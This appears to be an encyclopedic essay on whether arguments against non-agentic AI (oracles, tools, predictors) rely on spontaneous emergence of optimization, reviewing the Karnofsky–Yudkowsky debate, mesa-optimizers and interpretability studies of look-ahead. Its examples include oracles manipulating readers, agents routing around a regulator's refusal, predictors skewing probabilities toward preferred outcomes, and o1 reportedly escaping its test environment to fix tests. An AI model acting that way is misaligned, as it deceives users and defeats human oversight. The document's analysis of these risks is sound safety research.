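# Does the Case Against Non-Agentic AI Depend on Optimization Emerging by Itself?

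## What agency restriction removes from an AI system

Agency restriction is an approach to AI safety in which designers remove or limit a system's pursuit of goals, or its means of acting, but keep its knowledge and reasoning. The worry behind it is that a machine that plans better than people do might pursue the wrong goal and work around anyone who tries to stop it. If the danger comes from pursuing goals, a machine that only answers questions, estimates probabilities or finishes small jobs might provide much of the benefit at far less risk.

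Many critics of non-agentic AI come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They doubt that anyone can remove the agency from a capable AI without leaving it dangerous or making it useless. Judging their claim requires knowing exactly what a designer would remove.

### The five steps of an agent

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, a page on a reference site that largely reflects MIRI's thinking, describes a standard agent as a program that runs through five steps:

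1. It observes reality.
2. It builds a model of reality from those observations.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions or policies.
4. It chooses among them with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.
5. It carries out the choice.

Then it observes what actually happened, updates the model and starts again.

Steps 3 and 4 together are consequentialist cognition, which means choosing outputs or actions because of their predicted outcomes. (The term has no bearing on ethics here.) Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a chess program that searches far ahead and plays the move with the best expected result. The program considers only consequences on the board, whereas people can plan across domains. For example, a person might choose a chess move to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a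 car, and drive the car to get milk. A machine that could plan like this across many domains would begin to be a consequentialist about the real world, which is the kind of machine the safety debate concerns.

A system can also steer towards outcomes without forecasting anything. A program that learned Pong by trial and error may repeat the paddle movements that won before. Natural selection produced spiders that weave webs to catch prey, but it has no model of prey. Arbital calls such processes "pseudoconsequentialist". They differ visibly from real forecasting when conditions change. Human genes, for example, have not adjusted to birth control, because natural selection shaped them only in the ancestral environment.

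Optimization, the broader notion, is search or selection that reliably hits a narrow target from varied starting conditions. It matters a great deal whether that target is inside the system or in the world. A route planner searches for the shortest path on a stored map, so its target is an internal result. A self-driving car that reaches the address despite closed roads has a state of the world as its target. Both optimize, but only the car compensates for obstacles it meets in the world.

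### One request, six designs

Suppose someone asks an AI to find a treatment for a particular cancer. An unrestricted agent whose utility function is the number of patients cured would read the literature, forecast which compounds might work, order them and arrange the trials. If a regulator refused permission, the agent would treat the refusal as another obstacle and search for a policy that got past it.

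The oldest restriction is the oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Arbital's *Oracle* adds that people often assume such a system is "boxed", meaning physically or digitally confined. The crudest version is a *text-only oracle*, an ordinary agent whose only output is text on a screen. This design narrows step 5 and leaves the other four steps unchanged. Asked about the cancer, it would still search for the text whose effects on its readers score highest. That text might accurately describe a good drug, or it might be whatever gets the readers to do what the utility function favours. Arbital therefore counts this design as a full agent that acts through text.

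A *planning oracle* changes step 4. Write U for the utility of the outcome, π for a plan and E for expected value. An agent that outputs plans would pick the π with the highest

E[U | do(π)],

the expected utility given that it outputs π. The planning oracle picks the π with the highest

E[U | do(π), humans carry out π].

The extra condition removes the oracle's incentive to persuade the doctors, who take over step 5. Suppose treatment A would save 1,000 patients but has a 10% chance of adoption, treatment B would save 400 and has a 90% chance, and a rejected treatment saves nobody. The first formula gives A a score of 100 and B a score of 360. If a misleading sales pitch raised A's chance of adoption to 95%, A's score would rise to 950, so the first formula rewards the pitch. The second formula gives A 1,000 and B 400, with or without the pitch. However, the oracle still finds its plan by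 searching over states of the world, and the doctors may be unable to check it.

An *imitator* replaces steps 3 and 4 with a prediction of what a particular human would output, and it outputs that prediction regardless of the effects. Given the request, it would write what a specific oncologist would write, and it would not offer a treatment she could not have come up with. Imitation may still involve some consequentialist cognition, since oncologists plan and a faithful copy may have to represent their planning.

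A *predictor* here is a system trained only to assign accurate probabilities to data or statements. It can model and forecast events, but it does not choose its outputs for their effects. To use it for the cancer request, someone would have to break the request into statements such as "this compound shrinks this tumour in most patients", and the predictor would return a probability for each. People or other software would have to think up the compounds, pick the most promising and test it. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is a predictor of this kind.

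An *AI service* may keep all five steps of the loop, but it performs a bounded task on request, with limited time and resources. One service might screen ten thousand compounds against a single protein, return a ranking and stop. Another might draft the protocol for a trial. Either could forecast and choose within its own task, but neither would have the cure as its target, and people would combine the results. Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI as a whole could consist of such services.

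Agency in this sense is different from autonomy, intelligence and consciousness. Autonomy is how far a system operates without supervision, and a closely supervised planner can still run all five steps. An intelligent program may model and forecast very well without ever choosing or carrying out an action. The five steps also describe only what a system computes, which leaves open whether it experiences anything.

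### The exchange of 2012

The argument over these designs took its familiar form in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Institute. One of his objections was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". He had raised this distinction a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, in a conversation transcribed in GiveWell (2011).

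Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. He described an agent and a tool as two short programs with the same first instruction: calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. In terms of the five steps, a tool keeps the scoring but replaces the action with a display.

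He expected such a tool to be extremely useful. It could even help people work out how to build a safe agent, and they could inspect its reasoning without fear of being misled, because neither of its instructions told it to maximize anything through what it displayed. He also thought AI would probably develop as tools, because practically all existing software ran as a tool or could do so. He believed, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence consists of listing and scoring options before executing any of them. A programmer who could separate those stages could leave out execution. If the tool lacked data, it could recommend collecting more and let a person decide.

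Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and discussed the pseudocode Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn, in which a program goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky listed four components that nobody had explained: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to find good plans without trying every plan, and one to explain the result.

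On the third, he pointed to Rubik's Cube. Anyone can compute exactly what a given sequence of moves does, yet it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People had to invent new methods to do this. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, and its answers would depend on the parameter P and on which answers its search happened to reach most easily.

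Yudkowsky's example for the fourth component is a cancer cure. The tool displays a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures the disease. Humans ask why, but they cannot verify that the protein folds as the tool predicts. Suppose the designers then reward explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's grim illustration of what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient, as the program predicted, ends his life. The disease is gone at no cost, and the report was accurate. If the designers instead reward good outcomes and ignore accuracy, the program may do better by telling the patient something false.

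In the comments, Karnofsky proposed taking AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and having it print its best policy instead of following it. People would question the printout, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. Fixed routines, not driven by a utility function, would print the policy and answer the questions. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's target is a feature of its own sensory data, and that nobody knew how to point it at anything in the outside world. He added that a fixed routine could not describe "the effects" of a plan, because every plan has countless effects and somebody must select the ones people care about. A plan to free computer storage might delete everyone's music, and a program that didn't know people value music might not mention it. Karnofsky answered that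 software developers overcome this kind of difficulty all the time, and again cited Google Maps. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to settle anything about a machine as complex as a brain.

The disagreement therefore depended on how the tool displays its plans. If a fixed routine can make a superhuman plan intelligible, Karnofsky's tool does not optimize anything outside itself. But if making the plan intelligible requires choosing words for their effect on the reader, the tool is optimizing the reader's state of mind, which is part of the world. Karnofsky is plainly right about route maps, while Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about plans that no human could check. However, Yudkowsky showed only that the problem was unsolved, and he allowed that an interpretable planner of this kind was "not unthinkable".

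His other points were weaker as objections to the design. He argued that building a safe planning oracle would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent, which defends the Institute. He also denied that advice is the natural form of software, because operating systems allocate memory and trading programs place orders without asking anyone. That counts against Karnofsky's forecast of what people will build, but leaves open whether they could build software that only advises.

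Karnofsky later moved some way towards the critics. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. He had seen no AI researchers rely on the distinction between tools and agents. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its behaviour, seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made a system's inner workings hard to understand. He still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

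### What the critics ask of a restricted system

Even a tool that found the cancer treatment would not satisfy MIRI's side. They ask whether a restricted system could perform a pivotal act, meaning one large enough to prevent a later catastrophe, such as stopping others from building dangerous AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires a large positive difference a billion years from now and excludes a cure for cancer: "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". An AI that uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify, because it would give them time to solve the problem. The page also lists Google Maps, along with a rock that has "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, as perfectly safe but useless for this purpose.

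The arguments so far do not require a goal to emerge by itself. The text-only oracle is an agent by construction, and in Yudkowsky's reply the trouble comes from what the designers tell the planner to maximize. Yudkowsky made a further argument in an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quoted in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He held that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it must "hit a narrow target" among all possible answers. This establishes only an internal target, the right answer, and not a target in the world. Arbital raises the possibility that optimizing any system hard enough may produce consequentialist cognition inside it, which could give it a target in the world. Natural selection, for example, eventually produced humans who plan, although it does no planning itself.

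For a predictor, that would mean spontaneous emergence, in which world-directed optimization appears in a system whose training never rewarded the effects of its outputs. If this happens, leaving out steps 4 and 5 gives no lasting protection, because training may put them back. Would the critics have to change their minds if predictors never became optimizers by themselves?

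## The argument against agency restriction, premise by premise

Whether the case against non-agentic AI depends on optimization emerging by itself depends on what else the critics rely on. They rarely set out their case as a single argument, but Arbital's page on advanced nonagents outlines a dilemma in which a proposal to leave out part of the agent loop can fail in two ways. The aspects of agency may be so entangled that nobody can in practice remove one without the others, in which case the danger remains. Or removing enough agency to make the AI safe may leave it "safe but useless".

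The dilemma has a gap, because a design might remove the dangerous part of agency and keep the useful part. Arbital does not claim to have closed this gap. It describes four cases that would count as failures, and it allows that a sensible proposal is conceivable. Whoever made such a proposal would have to know how agency divides into parts, which parts cause which safety problems, and which parts a particular pivotal act requires.

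### Four ways to fail

The text-only oracle belongs under inseparability but supports it weakly, because the designer only limited the output to text and never tried to change how the system chooses. The planning oracle shows that a designer can also change how a system chooses.

In another case, someone builds an AI that only computes probabilities and never searches for a policy, and it manages its own thinking badly. Working on a hard question requires repeatedly choosing which line of thought to follow next, but this AI is not allowed to choose anything by its expected results, including its next thought. It therefore never becomes capable enough, or becomes capable only after rival designs that plan their own thinking. This is the only case that supports the charge of uselessness, and it contains two claims that need different evidence. Whether the design can work at all is a technical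 question, but whether it works soon enough depends on the competition, so a design that would be adequate without rivals might still fail.

An obvious repair is to let the AI choose its thoughts, but nothing else, by their expected results. Its target would then be an internal result, like the route planner's. But the search might not stay internal, in which case the designer would have solved the problem of uselessness and would now face the problem of inseparability.

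The third case concerns an imitator. Arbital assumes for the sake of argument that the imitator has to reproduce human planning, and concludes that the dangers "end up pretty much the same". That conclusion needs more support. When an imitator reproduces the letter an oncologist would write to a regulator to get a drug approved, planning about the world does shape the text, but that planning is about as good as hers and serves her ends. To be as dangerous as a superhuman agent, the imitator would have to plan better than she does, or for some other purpose.

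In the last case, the designers do not write a planner. They build a learner that, like the Pong program, repeats whatever behaviour earned a high reward, but they train it on an enormous scale and let it represent almost any kind of policy. The policies that earn the most reward turn out to be ones that model the world and plan. The designers still see a simple reward-follower, but the planning happens in a part of the system that they did not design and cannot easily inspect. Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest support for inseparability, since planning emerges even though the designers left it out. But it emerges because training rewarded results, and a predictor's training does not reward results.

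### Two arguments outside the dilemma

Even if a designer finds the gap and builds a useful AI that has no goals, some critics would still object that its outputs could be dangerous in themselves. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argues in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that the danger comes from how good the answers are, whether or not the model has a goal. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, attributes the danger to the search for plans that would accomplish something hard.

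The other objection is that people will add the agency themselves. Arbital asks how anyone would use a question-answering AI to avert the consequences of "somebody else building a more agenty AI". In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools in the market and also learn and reason better. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adds that a developer may accept the extra risk if a single agent is the easiest way to automate some valuable task and the first to do it gains a large advantage. *LLMs as a planning overhang* gives a simpler motive, that machine-learning researchers "love making things".

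People who disagree about the remedy accept this point. OpenAI, which builds agents, wrote in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that agentic systems are likely to be broadly useful if society can integrate them responsibly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues observe that the leading companies increasingly focus on building generalist agents, and offer their non-agentic design as an alternative for that reason.

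*Tools want to become agents* connects the two objections. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that her money, energy and influence allow, the answer may be to run the tool as an agent, because the tool is also one of her resources and perhaps the most powerful. A tool without any goal could recommend this because it is the correct answer.

### The premises

Put together, the case against agency restriction has seven premises:

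1. A restricted AI solves the problem only if it is much safer than an agent and can still do work that prevents a catastrophe.
2. That work requires consequentialist cognition, so an AI without it is useless for the purpose.
3. Narrowing an AI's output channel leaves its consequentialist cognition in place and still aimed at the world.
4. Outcome-based training produces consequentialist cognition even when the designers left it out.
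5. Training that rewards only accurate prediction or imitation also produces it, and aims it at the world. (This premise needs spontaneous emergence.)
6. An AI with no goal can still produce outputs that lead to catastrophe when people use them.
7. People will build agents anyway, either out of restricted systems or alongside them.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the charge of uselessness. Premises 3, 4 and 5 make up the charge of inseparability, and each covers a different kind of design. None of the three covers a planning oracle with a hand-written planner, because its designers included forecasting on purpose and it does not choose its words to persuade anyone. The critics need premise 6 or 7 to argue against that design.

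The argument is harder to make against a pure predictor. It has no planner behind a narrow channel, and nobody rewards it for results, so premises 3 and 4 do not apply. Only premise 5 implies that the predictor would become dangerous from within. A critic who gives up premise 5 can still argue that the predictor cannot do the necessary work, that its answers are dangerous, or that someone will turn it into an agent.

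### Three meanings of "optimization emerges anyway"

Three of the seven premises are easy to confuse because the slogan "optimization emerges anyway" fits all three. It can mean that optimization arises under outcome-based training (premise 4), that it arises in pure predictors (premise 5), or that users and developers add it (premise 7). An argument can start with one meaning and end with another.

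Suppose someone defends a predictor that estimates probabilities about cancer drugs. A critic replies that capable systems become optimizers anyway, and cites a program that learned to plan through reinforcement learning. The defender says nobody will train the predictor with reinforcement learning. The critic answers that some company surely will, because agents sell well. Both of the critic's claims may be true, but neither implies that the predictor would start to plan if it were trained as its designers intend.

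A shift of this kind occurs in Arbital's remark that consequentialism may be "a convergent or default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough". Its example is natural selection, which favours organisms whose behaviour leads to surviving offspring. This is selection by results in the world, much like outcome-based training, so the example is evidence for premise 4. But "anything" also includes prediction, where training compares a guess with the data regardless of the guess's effects.

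Arbital's second suggestion applies more directly to predictors. Some of the most effective ways of producing good answers may include consequentialist reasoning, so strong selection for good answers would favour them. A predictor might then plan its own calculations because planning makes it more accurate. But the goal of that planning is an accurate answer, which is an internal result, so to reach premise 5 the critic must also explain why the predictor would start choosing answers for their effects on the world. Arbital presents the idea as a worry and concedes that attempts to subvert consequentialism are not "automatically doomed".

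*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of MIRI, uses two of the meanings side by side. It first claims that AIs become more "driven" as engineers train them to be more effective, citing examples such as o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It then adds that companies are making their systems agentic on purpose, because customers want agents. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, so the example supports premise 4, and the commercial point supports premise 7. Neither point shows that a system trained without reward can't remain a tool, though a reader could easily conclude that no AI can.

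Titles can mislead in the same way. The argument titled "Tools want to become agents" is about the advice a tool would give, though the title sounds like a claim about what happens inside the tool. The "want" in Gwern's title mostly refers to pressure on the people who choose between designs.

The right response also depends on where planners come from. If prediction alone produced them, designers would need to detect them or find a form of training that prevents them. If outcome-based rewards produce them, designers can avoid training on those rewards and accept any loss of performance. If people add agency deliberately, better training will not stop them, and the remedy would have to be law or an agreement among developers.

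### Three reasons to expect planning systems

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith separates the reasons for expecting agency more than most writers do. He asks whether people will have strong incentives to build AI that has advanced capabilities, plans agentically and is strategically aware. A system plans agentically if it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. It is strategically aware when those models show what it could do if it gained power over people.

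A system that only answers questions can qualify as an agentic planner. But a text predictor that completes the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" with a plan would qualify only if it selected its output to promote an objective of its own.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. His premise therefore covers agency that arises as a side effect of what developers want, as well as agency they want, but he gives three separate reasons for the premise.

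The first is usefulness. Planning is powerful for complex, unfamiliar tasks that allow little trial and error, such as running an experiment or selling a new product. It may even help with prediction, because a system can plan which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. But Carlsmith also says that translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need agentic planning, at least at the levels of performance he knew. He thinks people have a poor record when they infer that an AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, writing complex code might seem to require high-level planning, but he found it unclear whether systems like GPT-3 planned in that way.

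Planning can also come from a combination of parts. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that splits the plans into tasks. The combined system pursues company earnings even though no single part does. He points out that this planning is not "emergent" in the sense of accidental, since someone designed the whole system to plan. The example therefore falls under premise 7.

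His second reason is that the available techniques may favour planners even for tasks that do not require them. Large training datasets may not exist for most useful tasks, so developers will want systems that learn new tasks from a few examples. The most efficient way to build one might be to train an agent in a rich environment, perhaps by reinforcement learning alongside other agents, and then adapt it to each task. This is close to premise 4, but adds that developers would choose the method because it is efficient.

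The third reason is that agency may be a by-product of sophistication, and here Carlsmith describes three different things that could happen:

- Optimizing a system for a task such as predicting text might produce internal computation that makes and executes plans.
- A system might infer strategically important facts that its designers never meant it to know.
- Simple systems might interact in ways that add up to agent-like behaviour.

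Only the first could be spontaneous emergence in a predictor, and he supports it by quoting the Arbital passage about natural selection, which he attributes to Yudkowsky. The second concerns knowledge, which a predictor can have without pursuing anything.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness. If planning systems were not uniquely useful for the tasks people care about, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort". He also ties the by-product argument to usefulness, saying that the more planning helps with a task, the more likely hard optimization is to produce it unasked. Premise 5 is therefore plausible partly because of premise 2. Premise 2 does not depend on premise 5, since planning could be indispensable for important work even if no predictor ever began to plan by itself.

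### Which critic relies on which premise

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and co-authors gave an influential account of unplanned optimization. They described inner optimizers, which are learned components that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. Their definition requires the objective to be explicitly represented, a condition that Carlsmith drops. Their idea appears here beside the other critics' main premises.

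| Critic | Main premise | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | Consequentialism is close to what makes advanced AI useful at all | 2 |
| Soares, with Yudkowsky, in *Aren't AIs just tools?* | Training for effectiveness makes AIs more driven | 4 |
| Hubinger and co-authors | Training can produce an inner optimizer with a different objective | 4, or 5 for a pure predictor |
| Veedrac | Very good answers put dangerous options within reach | 6 |
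| Wentworth, as paraphrased | Most plans that would achieve something hard involve seeking power | 6 |
| Gwern | Agents outcompete tools, so people will choose agents | 7 |

Only the argument from inner optimizers can depend mainly on optimization emerging by itself, and only when training rewards nothing but prediction. Yudkowsky's remark about "optimizing anything" also applies to predictors, but he introduces it as "another concern", after the argument from usefulness.

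## Whether optimization appears by itself in predictive systems

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument from inner optimizers its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although the person who designed it did.

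Training is also a search through possible settings of a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes. It keeps settings that do well on the training objective. The resulting network might run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer" and warn that its objective may differ from the training objective. In their example, designers reward a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The program may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the difference shows only when a maze has a blue door.

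The 2019 paper mostly discusses reinforcement learning, although it allows that inner optimizers could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. Premise 5 of the critics' case depends on whether they arise in a pure predictor and whether they have goals about the world. People who believe both often cite evidence of quite different things.

### Look-ahead, imitated goals and standing preferences

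Look-ahead inside a task means working out something about a later step and using it for the present one. A program that predicts a sonnet word by word may select a rhyme before reaching the end of the line, but its target is still an internal result, the right next word.

A predictor can also reproduce goal-directed behaviour that it found in its data, as the imitator did with the oncologist's letter. Given the first half of a letter in which a drug company presses a regulator for approval, an accurate predictor continues the pressure. Given the first half of the regulator's reply, it continues the refusal. The goal changes when the supposed writer does. (Such text can do harm, which is a separate objection to predictors.)

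A standing preference about the world would differ from both. A predictor that preferred the drug's approval would shift its predictions towards whatever made approval more likely, whether it was completing the company's letter, the regulator's reply or a table of trial results.

A predictor becomes an agent in its own right only if it has a standing preference for some outcome. With look-ahead, it makes forecasts but uses them only to produce its current answer. With imitated goals, it plans about the world, but the plans in separate outputs need not share an aim, since the company's letter and the regulator's reply favour opposing outcomes. A standing preference would make thousands of separate answers favour the same outcome. It would also persist when the prompt changed, so if operators blocked one route to that outcome, the predictor's other answers would still lead towards it by another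 route. Critics fear this behaviour in an unrestricted agent.

### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons why a network might come to run a search. One concerns the variety of situations it has to handle. Training can either tune a stock of heuristics in advance or build a search that works out each case as it comes up. They measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose that training supplies P bits in total, that the environment contains N situations which each need a different policy, and that it costs f(x) bits to build a search which contributes x bits in every situation. Training spreads the remaining bits over the N situations, so each situation receives

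(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this sum largest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build, so training can produce at most 20 bits of search. With 10 situations, heuristics alone give each situation 100 bits, while putting all of P into search gives each 20. With 1,000 situations, heuristics give 1 bit each and search still gives 20. The two are equal at 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but if it is even roughly right, it should apply to language models, because human writing covers an enormous variety of situations.

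Another reason is compression. A general program for finding paths is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, so they might produce the general program even if the training data contained only one maze.

A third reason applies especially to systems that learn from human text. People plan, so predicting them might require a process like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". A network that can reason about planners might then reuse the same machinery to plan. This explains imitated goals well, since a good model of an ambitious executive has to represent ambition. It does not yet explain a standing preference, which would require the machinery to serve some end other than predicting the executive and to keep serving it when the text was about somebody else.

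Yudkowsky argued earlier that even a question-answering machine must decide how to think. That is another way search could arise, but this search too would aim only at an accurate answer.

The 2019 paper also lists reasons to expect no search. When developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, it is generally better to prepare heuristics in advance. A penalty on running time would also favor such heuristics. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it can reach a search algorithm only if partial versions already help, and they may not. Finally, developers could make search less likely by training many narrow services instead of one general system, since each service would face fewer kinds of situations.

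Nobody has measured how these pressures balance in a large language model. Even if the pressures towards search are stronger, they explain only why a network would search, not what it would search for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a search comes with a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### What prediction rewards

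Developers train a language model to predict text by showing it a passage and having it assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They adjust the model according to the probability it gave the token that actually follows. The model then predicts the token after that from the actual text, whatever it predicted before, a practice called "teacher forcing". Its predictions never change the text that comes next, so no adjustment depends on what a prediction would have caused.

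*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) discusses other researchers' suggestion that teacher forcing may weaken even the pressure to plan a sentence. If a model fails to put "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan.

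A language model can use the computations it performs at one token when it predicts later ones, so training can reward it for working out early in a line what will help it predict the end. This qualifies the common claim that each prediction is scored alone, and it means that look-ahead can arise from pure prediction. The same process does not reward a preference about what readers do with the text, because the training data contain no readers who react to the model's guesses.

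Training also penalizes a standing preference wherever it makes predictions less accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a drug works, and a predictor that favours more drug trials reports 60% to encourage investors. Under the usual logarithmic score, its average penalty rises from about 0.61 to about 0.79. If cases like this come up often, training will weaken whatever produces the exaggeration.

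The remaining possibility is a preference that does not make predictions worse during training. As with the red doors, a predictor might be accurate on all its training data and still favour some outcome in situations unlike any it had seen. Training would not remove such a preference, but it would not select it over the countless other ways of behaving in those situations either. The critic needs a reason to expect this particular preference, and the Scientist AI proposal tries to bound how likely it is.

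### Look-ahead in a chess network

The most detailed evidence that a network can learn to look ahead through training comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives the board once and returns a probability for every legal move, yet it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

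The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They dropped those that a weaker version of the network could solve, because such puzzles might not need look-ahead, and kept about 22,500 that the full network solved. In each, the winning line includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

They then ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, and copied the internal state for one square from the altered run into the original run. At layer 10 of 15, replacing the state for the square the player will move to on their following turn had an average effect large enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct move to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, the most influential other square had an average effect that would cut 50% to about 37%. If the network reacted only to the present position,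 the landing square of the later move should matter no more than most others.

Two further tests supported the result. The team found a connection that often carries information from the later landing square back to the earlier one. Cutting it changed one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind, but in more than a tenth of the puzzles this reduced the correct move's chances by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal states as input, to predict the player's next move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

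Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

The relevance of this result to predictors depends on how Leela was trained. Its developers trained this version by supervised learning on records of an earlier version's search. For each position, the network had to predict how often the search had visited each move and, in a second output, the result of the game. Leela is therefore a predictor in form, and nobody rewarded this network for winning. But it learned to predict a planner that other people had built to win. The result supports the idea that modelling planners can require planning. It provides little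 evidence about whether a predictor of ordinary data would learn to plan, and no evidence about whether it would have preferences about anything beyond the board.

Later work on the same network shows that look-ahead may not control the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the network's preferred move after every layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning solution but the final output was wrong. They repeated the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles and found it working much as before, but the final layers had shifted the output towards safer play. In 87.3% of the puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one.

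To check the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal states away from its preference for safety, which recovered the right answer in 71.7% of the puzzles. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, the network's second output, which predicts results, rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer picks the option that scores highest. Leela contains look-ahead and a way of scoring positions, but its learned preferences often determine which move it plays. So even if researchers found a search inside a language model, they would still have to show that the search determines what the model writes.

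### Planning a word ahead

Language models are closer to the systems the critics have in mind. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "starving rabbit". An internal feature represented "rabbit" as the planned ending. When the researchers changed the planned word inside the model, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

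This is look-ahead in a language model, and it is more flexible than anything in the chess experiments. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku's training went beyond predicting text, so the result cannot show that prediction alone produced the planning.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same planning ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They counted something as planning only if an internal representation caused the model both to produce a particular later word and to write text leading up to it. Being able to read a future word from the model's internal states was not enough, because one can also read off the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6, which does no planning. Other researchers had claimed that models plan stories in advance because a probe could detect, for instance, which animal would appear. When Hanna and Ameisen copied the relevant internal state from one story prompt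 into another, the first prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

In their simplest test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected noun is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for the expected noun were already active before the model produced the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed.

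A predictor with no goals would also have to estimate which noun the writer is about to use in order to estimate the probability of "an". One can describe this computation as planning to write "accountant" or as predicting that the writer will. The target is the text in both descriptions, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the first.

Most of this work used instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, but Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base models, which lack that further training. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an". They were much worse at a similar task, choosing "is" or "are" after calculating how many dogs were left. The researchers attribute both differences to the kinds of text each version learned from. These results are the study's closest evidence on pure predictors, and they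 suggest that planning one word ahead does not need outcome-based training. However, the study compares only success rates for base models.

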